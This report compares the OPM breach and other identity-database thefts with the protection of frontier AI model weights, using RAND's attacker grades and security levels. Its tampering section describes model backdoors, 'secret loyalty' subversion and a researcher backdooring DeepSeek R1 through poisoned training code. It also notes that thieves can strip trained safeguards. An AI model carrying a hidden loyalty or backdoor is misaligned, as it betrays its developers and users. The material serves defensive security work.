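# Lessons from Major Government Identity-Data Breaches for Securing Frontier Model Weights

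## Identity databases, model weights and the attackers who want them

An identity database holds a government's records identifying people, such as names, identity numbers, photographs, fingerprints or background checks. Intruders, including other states, have stolen such databases from several governments, and official inquiries have documented what went wrong. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Companies that build frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time, now have to protect the weights from some of the same intruders.

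Little is publicly known about stolen model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI risks, reported no confirmed and publicly documented theft as of December 2025. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press coverage of models from Meta and Mistral. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that weights are safe, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. Identity-database breaches have a longer record, which can inform the protection of weights if the two assets and their attackers are similar enough.

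### What an identity database holds

Most states run several identity databases. A population register records each person's basic legal facts (name, date and place of birth, parents, address) and usually a number that links the entry to tax, health and pension files. Passport and identity-card systems add photographs and often fingerprints. Vetting systems cover fewer people in much more depth, because applicants for a security clearance must disclose debts, foreign contacts, relatives, past drug use and sometimes psychiatric treatment.

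Police officers, border guards, benefits clerks and election officials query identity databases all day, and in many countries banks and telephone companies also use them to check their customers. If a national register went offline for a week, people could not collect a passport or open an account. The operator therefore has to keep the data accessible to a large number of offices, many of them outside the agency that owns the records, and a weakness in any of these offices can let an attacker in.

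Criminals want identity records mainly for fraud. A foreign intelligence service can use them to find people. Vetting files show which officials are in debt or have relatives within reach of the service's own police, which helps it identify people it might recruit or coerce. Fingerprints help to expose spies who cross borders under false names. A diplomat's absence from the foreign ministry's personnel records can suggest that they may work for another agency. A copied register also helps a service to invent cover identities that survive a routine check. Background investigations are among the most revealing of these records, and intruders took those of federal employees from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM).

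### What model weights are and where copies sit

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the outputs, so they contain everything the model has learned. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which is consistent with RAND's description of frontier models as reaching terabytes. Using the weights costs far less than training them. RAND cited training estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since surpassed, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (word fragments).

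Inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, multiplies copies of the weights because the machines doing it must hold them in memory. RAND listed five environments that need protection: training, research on large trained models, internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model itself. Many of the machines belong to cloud partners. Backups and half-forgotten research copies add to the total, and RAND treated extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops, though she expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centres. Encryption protects a copy in storage or in transit, but the chips have to compute on unencrypted numbers, so a determined intruder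 can target the weights while they are in use.

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights file needs only enough computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into), which the weights themselves may reveal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect research know-how, describes the result as an immediate, deployable capability. The thief can run the model or fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) without doing any research.

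The developer's safeguards offer little protection once the weights are stolen. Some are separate software, such as request filters and systems that ban abusive accounts, which a thief has no reason to install. Others, such as a trained refusal to help with weapons, are part of the weights, and Thiergart warned that a thief can remove them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, raises the possibility that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. A company that released such a model would risk legal action, a damaged reputation and the loss of customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a thief faces none of these constraints.

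A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on that model's outputs. This is called distillation. In a joint warning from September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens from American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

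### RAND's attackers, routes and security levels

People debating how well a company should protect its model weights mostly use terms that RAND introduced in its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies. It graded attackers by "operational capacity" (OC), listed the ways they might attack, and defined a security level (SL) to match each grade.

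| Grade | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist attempt |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Opportunistic hacking |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicate, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Standard operation by a leading state agency |
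| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority state operation |

An insider is anyone with legitimate access, including contractors and partners' staff. RAND put insiders in the third grade because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a crime syndicate, although the defences only partly overlap.

The top grade, OC5, far exceeds the threats a company normally plans for. It describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They also have infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades, legal cover, and the power to intercept communications. The grades describe operations, and a single country can mount operations of several grades. The most capable states can run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, and reserve OC5 for a handful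 of targets. Whether model weights are among those targets depends on how much a government wants them. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest security level, expect the incentive to be strong once a company comes close to automating AI research.

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access-control system, and bypassing it. The rest cover AI-specific attacks, unusual access to data or networks (wiretaps, for instance), physical entry, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that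 remain secret. Five of the 38 vectors are specific to AI. The other 33 would work about as well against a population register, and this overlap is the best reason to expect lessons from identity-database breaches to apply to model weights.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker. Eight vectors were scored as likely infeasible for the three lower grades but feasible for states, so a company that has planned only for criminals may not have considered them. The scores show the rough middle of the experts' opinions and are not measurements. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and about ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about side-channel attacks, which read secrets from physical traces such as stray emissions, and about large stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. They also disagreed much more about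 OC4 and OC5, so the framework is least reliable for the attackers who matter most for frontier weights.

RAND's five security levels are meant to stop increasingly capable attackers. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professional opportunists but does not try to stop insiders. SL3, aimed at crime syndicates and insiders, reduces the number of people with access and lets the rest reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4, aimed at routine state operations, moves the critical protections from software into hardware. SL5, aimed at top-priority operations (OC5), keeps weights that are not in production use on a network with no outside connection. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from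 the national security community. Opinions on the upper levels ranged from believing the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to believing no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Informal estimates place frontier companies at or below SL3 on this scale. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 in December 2024. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the newspaper's finding, from two people familiar with the matter, as "at or just below" level 3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both companies below it. Either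 rating means that neither company could count on keeping out a capable state.

### The two assets side by side

| | Identity database | Frontier model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Gigabytes as text, terabytes with images | Terabytes |
| Authorised users | Often thousands, across many offices | From tens to about a thousand |
| Value of a partial copy | High | Low |
| Ageing | Slow | Faster, as newer models appear |
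| Can the loss be undone? | Partly | No |
| Harm from tampering | Invented, altered or erased people | Degraded or disloyal models |

Identity databases and model weights can be similar in size. A kilobyte of text on each of 50 million people comes to 50 gigabytes, a fraction of the size of a frontier model. Adding a 50-kilobyte photograph of each person increases the register by 2.5 terabytes, which puts it in the same range as the trillion-weight model above. Copying time therefore depends a good deal on which part of a register the intruder wants.

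The figures for authorised users of weights are less certain. Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees of the leading companies could interact with weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests letting many people use the model through narrow interfaces while very few can read the file. This approach is harder to apply to a register, because its users need to read individual records.

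For a defender, the most useful difference may be how much a partial copy is worth to a thief. Each identity record is useful on its own, so an intruder who is cut off after copying one per cent of a vetting database still has complete files on real officials. Model weights depend on one another, so a thief with half of them probably has no working model, though the fragment might reveal something about its design. Interrupting a theft of weights halfway can therefore defeat it, whereas interrupting a theft of records only limits the damage.

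After a theft, an AI developer has fewer remedies than a government. A government can try to revoke stolen data, making it useless by cancelling or replacing identity numbers and documents, though it cannot issue new fingerprints or a new date of birth. A developer cannot revoke a model file that runs on somebody else's hardware. Its main consolation is that the stolen model loses its commercial edge as better ones appear, but the model keeps any dangerous capabilities it had when it was stolen.

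### Tampering

Attackers can also tamper with either asset without stealing anything. An intruder who can write to a register can create a citizen who never existed, delete an arrest warrant or change someone's nationality. The counterpart for a model is a hidden change to its behaviour. IAPS's *AI Integrity* distinguishes sabotage, which degrades a model's abilities, from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. Subversion can involve a backdoor, where a trigger phrase sets off malicious behaviour, or a "secret loyalty", where the model pursues the attacker's aims without any trigger. IAPS thinks current models cannot yet sustain a secret loyalty, but backdoors are already practical. In 2025 a lone security researcher backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by planting text in public code repositories that its developer used for training. Defences against theft do not necessarily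 prevent tampering. An egress limit, for example, caps how much data can leave a network per unit of time, so it cannot stop an attack that removes no data. RAND's 2024 framework deliberately covers only theft, so a company could fully meet one of its security levels and still be exposed to poisoned training data. Thiergart and colleagues include integrity among the goals of their draft standard. Thiergart had argued in her 2025 talk that sabotage becomes more attractive as rivals draw level, since a state with an equally good model has less to gain from stealing its competitor's model and more to gain from damaging it.

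## The breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, step by step

OPM is the US federal government's human resources agency. It keeps personnel files on federal employees, and at the time of the breach it also oversaw more than two million background checks and clearance investigations a year. Between 2013 and 2015, intruders copied records on about 22 million people from its systems. The breach is the best-documented theft of identity data that officials have attributed to another state.

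Most public knowledge of the breach comes from *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report by the Republican majority staff of the House Oversight Committee, who investigated for a year. They interviewed officials and contractors and obtained internal documents, but OPM answered none of the committee's early requests both completely and on time. The committee issued a subpoena in February 2016. During the investigation, OPM also returned a security company's forensic device with its contents erased. The committee's Democratic members rejected the report's conclusions, but their own account of how the intruders got in matches the chronology in the report.

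### The earliest traces, 2012 and 2013

The first known access dates from July 2012. Investigators learned this only in 2015, from malware they found on the network, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). Identity Week identified the malware as Hikit. The next known activity, in November 2013, was connected to a later theft of technical documents. The first activity linked to the theft of background and personnel records followed in December 2013, but OPM did not identify it until April 2015.

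OPM kept too few logs, or records of activity on its network, for anyone to reconstruct what the intruders did from July 2012 to December 2013. A committee staffer told Nextgov that the country would probably never know what they accessed in that period (*Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012*, 2016). The published totals therefore cover only the thefts that investigators could establish. Because of the missing logs, the committee's staff also could not fully explain how and when the attackers first got in.

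### An outside warning, and the decision to watch

On 20 March 2014 US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's response team for computer attacks, told OPM that a third party had seen data leaving OPM's network. That month OPM began logging traffic in and out of the Personnel Investigations Processing System (PIPS), which handled its background investigations. It had not been logging this traffic before.

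OPM and US-CERT decided to leave the intruder in place for a while and watch. Defenders often have good reason to do this, because closing one entry point while missing another warns the intruder and leaves a way back in. Watching can also reveal what the intruder is looking for, and here OPM learned that the target was background-investigation data.

While OPM watched, the intruder copied manuals and other documents about the systems that held the background files. A witness who worked on the response told the committee that the documents would help an attacker understand how those systems were built, and that some might contain account names, machine names or network addresses. According to Nextgov, the intruder also took the names of some contractors and the last four digits of their Social Security numbers.

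OPM had therefore left a guide to its most sensitive systems within reach of an intruder who had not yet entered them. Its defenders knew about this intruder and roughly what they wanted, but did not know whether anyone else was on the network. The committee's staff thought the discovery should have set off a high-level alarm across several agencies.

### The second intruder and the failed eviction

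On 7 May 2014, about seven weeks after the warning, someone logged in to OPM's network with a username and password belonging to KeyPoint Government Solutions. KeyPoint was the contractor that did most of the fieldwork for OPM's background investigations. Its investigators had legitimate access to OPM's records through an electronic portal, according to the D.C. Circuit's *In re: U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation* (2019), an appeal ruling on lawsuits by victims. A login from a KeyPoint account was therefore not unusual. The intruder installed malware called PlugX and created a backdoor, a hidden way back into the network.

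OPM lacked strong authentication at this step. Two-factor login requires something besides a password, usually an identity card inserted in a reader, so a thief who has only the password cannot get in. Federal agencies had long been under orders to use it, but 99 per cent of OPM users needed only a password. The Register (2016) reported that this was why the stolen credentials gave the intruder free access to the agency's servers. OPM also let people connect from computers that the government did not own, and stopped this only after the breach.

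Someone without the resources of a state could have logged in with the stolen password, such as one capable professional (OC2 on RAND's scale) or a former colleague of a careless contractor. Getting the KeyPoint credentials may have been harder, but the published accounts do not explain how the intruder did it.

The committee's staff called the intruder OPM was watching Hacker X1 and the one with the KeyPoint login Hacker X2, although either could have been a team. The staff could not be sure that X2 was new to the network in May. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said that two attackers were already established by the beginning of 2014, which would fit the traces from December 2013. If he was right, X2 had already reached OPM before May, and the KeyPoint login gave it a better foothold.

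OPM's staff were watching X1 and did not notice X2. In late May, X1 loaded keyloggers, which record what a person types, onto the workstations of several database administrators. An administrator's password might have given X1 direct access to the background files, so OPM and the Department of Homeland Security moved up a plan they called the "Big Bang". On 27 May they shut down servers and cleaned the infected machines.

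OPM had planned the operation around X1, the only intruder it could see. The operation removed X1, and OPM believed it had solved the problem. X2 still had the foothold it had gained almost three weeks earlier. OPM had improved its monitoring since March, but a committee staffer told Nextgov that the improvements were not enough to reveal the malware X2 had installed.

OPM could have responded more widely by requiring two-factor login from everyone, including contractors, as soon as it learned in March that someone was after the background files. The KeyPoint password alone would then not have been enough to log in that May. The committee's staff believed that this would have significantly delayed or reduced the later thefts. By 27 May the same step would have achieved less, because X2 had a backdoor and no longer depended entirely on the password.

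An AI developer who found an intruder near its model weights would face the same choice between watching and acting. It could watch for longer, since a partial copy of the weights is of little use, but only if it could reliably stop the copying in time. OPM could not have been sure of doing that with its own data, because it did not know how many intruders it had.

### Three thefts in nine months

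X2 reached the background files less than a month after the eviction. On 5 June, malware was installed on a KeyPoint web server, according to Krebs on Security (2016). Later that month, X2 opened a remote desktop session, which lets a user operate one computer from another, and contacted important servers that supported background investigations. The committee's staff took this as a sign that X2 had gained higher privileges. Dark Reading (2016) reported that the attackers had also put PlugX on one of OPM's key database servers and, by 23 June, had reached the PIPS mainframe, the large central computer that stored the background data.

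OPM lacked effective separation between parts of its network. In a well-divided network, the mainframe sits in its own zone and accepts connections from only a few machines and accounts, so an intruder with a contractor's login has to defeat another set of controls to reach it. Chaffetz compared OPM's network to a building where nobody checks visitors once they are inside: "Once you get on the other side of the wall, they just believe you." His staff recommended a "zero trust" design, in which users must prove their identity and their right to use each resource, wherever they are on the network.

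X2 carried out the first mass theft in July and August 2014, copying the background-investigation files and moving them off the network. On 29 July the attackers registered the domain opmlearning.org, which could easily pass for an OPM training site, and used it to control their malware. OPM had been logging traffic to and from PIPS since March, but nobody recognised the theft while it was happening.

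On 10 July 2014 the press reported the intrusion that OPM had found in March. The next day OPM (2014) reassured its employees with a notice headed "No Loss of PII Reported in OPM Network Breach" (PII is personally identifiable information). The notice said that employees did not need to do anything and credited the discovery to constant monitoring by OPM and the Department of Homeland Security, without mentioning that a third party had raised the alarm. OPM may have believed what it wrote about personal data, because it did not know about X2. But it had known since the spring that someone wanted the background files. When it acknowledged that summer that the intruder had taken material, it did not tell the public that the material concerned the systems holding those files.

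As part of its response to the March breach, OPM hired a contractor, Imperatis, in June 2014 to rebuild its computer infrastructure. X2 was still on the network when the project began.

The second theft was of personnel records that OPM kept in a data centre run by the Department of the Interior, which offered shared services to other agencies. According to Fruhlinger's *The OPM hack explained* (2018), the attackers had moved from OPM's network to a server there by October 2014, and in December they copied 4.2 million records, again without the defenders' knowledge. Separation failed here too, since access to one agency's network led to a data centre belonging to another.

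The attackers took the fingerprint data last. They registered another domain for controlling malware, wdc-news-post.com, on 3 March 2015, and the fingerprint data appears to have left the network on or around 26 March. OPM had adopted two-factor login for remote users in early 2015, a control that the committee's staff argued would have shut the intruder out. But if OPM made the change before 26 March, the attackers may have taken the fingerprints through malware that was already on the network and did not need to log in.

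### Discovery in April 2015

On 15 April 2015 an engineer in OPM's security operations centre found an unfamiliar digital certificate, a file used to set up encrypted connections. *OPM discovered last year's massive data breach, not contractor* (Dissent, 2016) identified the engineer as Brendan Saulsbury, who worked for an OPM contractor. Malware on the network was using the certificate to communicate with opmsecurity.org, a domain someone had registered in April 2014 under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's alter ego. OPM had no such site and reported the traffic to US-CERT.

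The malware had last contacted the domain in March, so OPM found the intrusion after the attackers had finished all the known thefts. OPM found it 343 days after the KeyPoint login and 33 months after the first trace in July 2012.

OPM called in Cylance, a security company whose scanning tool it already used, and installed Cylance's more powerful product on about 13,000 machines. According to the committee's report, as quoted by Dark Reading, the alerts "lit up like a Christmas tree". Cylance's president, Stuart McClure, told Dark Reading that his company had found more than 2,000 pieces of malware.

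Another company, CyTech, demonstrated a product at OPM on 21 April, and press reports two months later credited it with the discovery. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Evidence Obtained By Committee Debunks Claim That CyTech Was First to Discover* (2016) rejected this claim, citing US-CERT reports and interviews with three OPM security staff. CyTech's tool found the same malware five or six days after OPM did. The committee majority's timeline also dates the discovery to 15 April, so there is little reason to doubt that date.

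Establishing the size of the breach took longer. OPM classified the loss of personnel records as a major incident on 23 April and notified Congress a week later. It classified the loss of background files as a major incident on 20 May and notified Congress on 27 May. The public learned of the personnel records loss on 4 June and of the full scale of the background files loss on 9 July, almost a year after the attackers stole the first of those files.

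### How many people the thefts affected

In the summer of 2015, OPM announced that the stolen personnel records covered 4.2 million people and that the stolen background files contained the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million. Adding these totals gives 25.7 million, which is too high because 3.6 million people were in both sets. The following breakdown uses OPM's figures with the overlap removed, as circulated by the federal Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2015).

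| Where a person's data appeared | People |
|---|---|
| Background files only | 17.9 million |
| Both sets | 3.6 million |
| Personnel records only | 0.6 million |
| Total | 22.1 million |

Of the 21.5 million people in the background files, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation. Most of the other 1.8 million were applicants' spouses or partners, whose Social Security numbers the forms required.

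The 21.5 million includes the people whose fingerprints were stolen. OPM first estimated that group at 1.1 million. In September 2015, five months after the discovery, OPM (2015) raised the estimate to 5.6 million, about a quarter of the people in the background files. It had found archived records that it had not previously analysed.

The totals leave out many people in the files. Applicants also had to list parents, siblings, friends and foreign contacts, and OPM did not count those listed without Social Security numbers, though the thieves may have obtained their names, addresses and dates of birth. Some files contained investigators' interview notes, and the thieves also took the usernames and passwords applicants had used to fill out their forms online. OPM considered anyone investigated since 2000 highly likely to be affected. Chaffetz said that some records went back to the mid-1980s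 and included people who had applied for government jobs but never got them.

These figures count copied records and don't show whether anyone changed them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015) found no evidence of tampering, but relayed the view that intruders could have altered or invented personnel files without detection from 2012 onwards. A source in the intelligence community asked Krebs on Security whether the intruders might also have granted clearances to people they had recruited. Logs are missing for the early period, so the lack of evidence only weakly suggests that no one tampered with the records.

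### The majority report and the Democratic rebuttal

The majority staff concluded that the breach was preventable. They called OPM's failure to put basic security in place after years of warnings from its inspector general a "failure of culture and leadership, not technology". They also accused the agency of misleading the public about the damage and making false statements to Congress.

Their case rested partly on spending. OPM spent $7 million a year on cybersecurity in fiscal years 2013 to 2015, which Chaffetz described as the lowest among most agencies. The tables in his staff's report show that OPM spent the least of the 24 agencies listed in 2015, but that the Small Business Administration spent less in 2013 and 2014. The comparison is also a poor guide to how much OPM needed to spend, since few of the other agencies held vetting files on millions of people.

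Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, replied with a 21-page staff memo on the day the report came out. He argued that the majority had neglected the role of contractors. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) described a well-planned campaign in which thieves took sensitive data on federal employees from both OPM and its private contractors. The thieves used a contractor's credentials to disguise their first movements inside OPM. Cummings considered the government's security requirements for contractors inadequate.

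The two sides also disagreed about Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer. Chaffetz said that she had failed to work with the inspector general and had at times misled and thwarted that office. Cummings replied that OPM had caught the intruders with tools Seymour had introduced, and that Chaffetz had demanded her resignation before the investigation began. Seymour resigned in February 2016. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, had stepped down in July 2015.

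Cummings also argued that nobody in the intelligence community or anywhere else had detected the attackers before OPM's new tools did. This is fair for X2, but a third party noticed X1's theft of data in March 2014. Much of the majority's criticism is based on that warning. OPM had a year after it to strengthen its defences before the last theft.

The two accounts of the contractors' role are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. The attackers obtained a KeyPoint password, and OPM required nothing else to log in. Better security at KeyPoint might have protected that password, whereas two-factor login at OPM would have protected the agency against a password stolen from any contractor. The majority therefore had the stronger argument about which fix mattered more. But the Democrats were right that the government had given contractors access to its most sensitive files without holding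 them to adequate standards.

The courts have not settled how to divide the blame. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit allowed victims to pursue a Privacy Act claim against OPM for failing to establish proper safeguards, and denied KeyPoint the immunity that contractors can have when they follow the government's instructions. The judges were deciding whether the lawsuits could continue, so they assumed the victims' allegations were true.

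### The attribution to China

The majority staff's report attributed the breach discovered in March 2014 to a group called Axiom and those discovered in April 2015 to a group called Deep Panda. Federal News Network reported that the staff based these attributions on malware and methods that matched earlier hacks publicly linked to the same groups. Security companies have tied both groups to China, but the staff did not name a country. Chaffetz said only that they believed the hack "came from overseas".

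Such matches are useful but inconclusive evidence, because different groups can share malware and companies draw the boundaries between groups differently. For example, analysts had widely suspected Deep Panda of the 2015 breach at the health insurer Anthem, but the committee's staff attributed it to a group unconnected with the OPM breach.

The staff judged that the two intrusions were "likely connected and possibly coordinated", although OPM had described the attackers as unrelated. The intruders used similar malware and infrastructure, struck at similar times, and registered domains under the names of Marvel characters, including Tony Stark and Steve Rogers. X1 also took the manuals shortly before X2 went after the systems they described, which fits a joint operation. This evidence is circumstantial, because two separate teams with the same target and the same suppliers could have left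 much the same traces.

US officials became more definite over time about China's role. In July 2014 a senior official told *The New York Times* that investigators had traced the first intrusion to China but did not know whether the Chinese government was involved (McLaughlin, 2014). In June 2015, one day after the head of the National Security Agency declined to name anyone, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, called China the "leading suspect". He added that the United States would not have hesitated if it had the same opportunity. John Bolton, then national security adviser, publicly blamed China in September 2018, according to Botek's *Office of Personnel Management data breach (2015)*. Attorney General William Barr did so in a February 2020 speech transcribed by Rev (2020), and FBI director Christopher Wray did so in July 2020 at the Hudson Institute, a think tank.

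Barr and Wray both mentioned OPM as one item in a list of Chinese data thefts, so the public has to rely largely on their word, which may rest on intelligence they cannot release. China's foreign ministry said in 2015 that speculation about the country's role was neither "responsible nor scientific". Firstpost's *US congressional probe finds that Office of Personnel Management hacks could have* reported that Beijing denied the accusation.

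An arrest in August 2017 came closest to putting the question before a court. The FBI detained Yu Pingan, a 36-year-old from Shanghai, at Los Angeles airport and accused him of distributing Sakula, malware that attackers had used against several US companies. Security researchers had linked Sakula to the OPM breach, but MeriTalk (2017) noted that the complaint did not mention OPM. SecurityWeek described the malware as rarely used, which makes a connection more likely but does not prove one.

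The stolen data's apparent absence from criminal markets also points towards espionage. The Congressional Research Service reported in July 2015 that no OPM records had turned up there, and that sellers who claimed to have some were offering data from elsewhere. Criminals would normally try to sell such records, whereas an intelligence service would keep them. Krebs on Security, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that the CIA withdrew several officers from the embassy in Beijing after the breach. The CIA ran its own background checks, so the names of its officers under State Department cover would have been missing from OPM's files, and that absence could have exposed them.

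The Congressional Research Service considered criminal charges over the breach unlikely. In May 2014 the Justice Department had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies and a labour union, but the US government treated spying for national security as something all countries do and preferred to respond with counterintelligence. Barr's 2020 speech was consistent with this, since the charges he announced against four members of China's military were over the theft of data from Equifax, a private credit-reporting company.

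## When a lesson from one breach applies to another target

A reader of the OPM story might conclude that an AI developer should require two-factor login, divide up its network and encrypt its files. Each of these may be good advice, but the OPM breach is evidence for it only if four premises hold:

1. The weakness helped to cause the breach.
2. The AI developer has the same weakness.
3. The remedy would protect weights as it would have protected records.
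4. The attacker would not simply get in another way.

If a premise fails, the remedy may still be worth adopting, but the case for it has to come from somewhere else.

### How each premise can fail

Auditors usually find many faults in a breached agency, but the intruders may have used only a few of them. In June 2015 Michael Esser, who ran audits for OPM's inspector general, told a House hearing that OPM had no accurate inventory of its servers, had failed to scan some of them for flaws, and had 11 systems without a valid security authorisation. When Elijah Cummings asked whether any of these failings had led to the breach, Esser said he did not know enough about how it had happened to answer (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *OPM: Data Breach*, hearing transcript, 2016).

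Victims' accounts of the cause can also mislead. The Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* argues that breached organisations tend to exaggerate the attacker's skill, because this distracts from their own lapses and can support an insurance claim. In 2015 the British telecoms company TalkTalk called one intrusion "significant and sustained". Police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old, and the attack used an old technique that basic security blocks.

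An AI developer may not share OPM's weakness. Tony Scott, then the US government's chief information officer, told the hearing that "zero trust" designs were difficult or impossible to apply to some of the oldest federal systems. A young company has few systems of that age, but it has problems that OPM did not, and it would miss them if it checked only for OPM's faults. Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He said that the firmware (built-in software) of AI chips is usually not audited, and that training software depends on sprawling collections of other people's code.

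Some remedies for records have no equivalent for weights. After the OPM breach, the House Oversight Committee recommended that agencies use Social Security numbers less. OPM's director, Archuleta (2015), said in written testimony in *OPM Data Breach* that the agency was considering tools to hide data even from privileged users who did not need it. These measures work because a record consists of separate fields and a clerk can often work with some of them blank, but the machines that run a model must together have all of its weights.

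Closing one route of attack helps even when others remain open, if the next one costs more, takes longer or is easier to notice. A criminal who finds that a stolen password no longer works may move on to another victim, but a state that badly wants the data may try to recruit an employee.

### Encryption and valid credentials

At the June hearing, Katherine Archuleta admitted under questioning that OPM had not encrypted the stolen Social Security numbers. A federal employees' union called this "absolutely indefensible". Andy Ozment, a cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, replied that encryption would not have protected the data in this case. The system has to decrypt records for legitimate users, so an intruder with a user's credentials can read them too. In written testimony a week later, Archuleta said security experts had told her the same. The intruders had stolen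 privileged users' credentials and could decrypt the data.

Both officials had an interest in this argument, since it made OPM's omission look harmless. But *The Uses and Abuses of Cryptography* (2015), a post on Columbia University's computer science site, had made the same argument four months earlier about the theft from the health insurer Anthem. It pointed out that a database in constant use is effectively decrypted, because the key has to be in the computer's memory. An intruder can look for the key or simply query the database. According to the post, encryption is most useful where the operating system cannot protect the data, as with lost laptops, backups, discarded disks and storage on someone else's computers.

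If the officials were right, the missing encryption did not cause the OPM theft, so the breach is no evidence that AI developers should encrypt their weights. Developers still have good reason to encrypt them, because encryption protects backups and half-forgotten research copies, the kind of stored data the Columbia post was about. It does much less for a model in use, because its weights must be readable, though special hardware can reduce this exposure. An attacker who finds the stored copies encrypted will probably target the machines that run the model, so the benefit depends on how well the developer defends those machines.

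Stolen credentials are less useful against model weights in one respect, because a customer's account gives no access to the file. To copy it, a thief needs the access of an engineer, an administrator or the software that loads the model. Encryption can therefore protect weights better than it could have protected OPM's records, provided that few accounts can decrypt the file and staff do not use those accounts for everyday work.

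### Whether basic controls would have prevented the OPM theft

The committee's published summary called the breach preventable without qualification, but according to Krebs on Security, the full report found that basic controls and faster use of new security tools could have delayed the theft, reduced it or potentially prevented it.

It is easier to defend the claim that two-factor login would have delayed the OPM attackers than the claim that it would have stopped them. It would have blocked the stolen KeyPoint password, but nobody knows how the attackers first got in, so nobody can show that it would have kept them out. If the two intruders, X1 and X2, were working together, X1 was already inside and might have let X2 in. Even a delay would have been valuable, because OPM was installing better detection tools at the time.

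Broader claims about basic controls have a similar gap. At the June hearing, Representative Gerald Connolly cited an estimate from the director of CERT, the government's computer emergency team, that three measures could prevent about 85 per cent of breaches: limiting administrators' privileges, letting only approved programs run, and continuously patching software. The estimate appears to cover breaches in general, many of which are carried out by attackers much weaker than a state. It could be correct even if the same measures stopped very few of a leading state's priority operations.

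The attackers' simple methods at OPM are a poor guide to their capabilities. The Belfer Center describes a "conservation of sophistication", in which capable states use the least advanced tool that will do the job. Widely available tools save money, make an attack harder to trace, and let a state keep its best tools secret until it needs them. The Center's example is Equation, a hacking group that was probably part of the US National Security Agency. Equation could hide malware in a hard drive's firmware, where it survived even if the owner wiped the disk. Researchers believe the group used this technique only five times, so a victim of one of its other operations could easily have underestimated it.

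Rob Joyce, who led the NSA's hacking unit, also said in January 2016 that state operations do not commonly depend on zero-days, The Register reported. He said persistence and focus are enough to get into big corporate networks, and other routes are easier and less risky. The OPM breach therefore shows the least its attackers could do and reveals little about what they would have tried if the password had failed.

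Basic controls still help. "Well-run networks really do make our job hard," Joyce also said, according to Good Morning America. He recommended limiting access to people who need it, dividing networks into segments, having an administrator watch for anomalies, and hiring testers to look for holes. Joyce had a reason to encourage American companies to improve their security, but he also knew from experience what slowed his own staff down. For an AI developer, the OPM breach is good evidence that basic controls are a minimum, but it cannot show that they would be enough against a state willing to spend more.

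### Breaches and defences missing from the record

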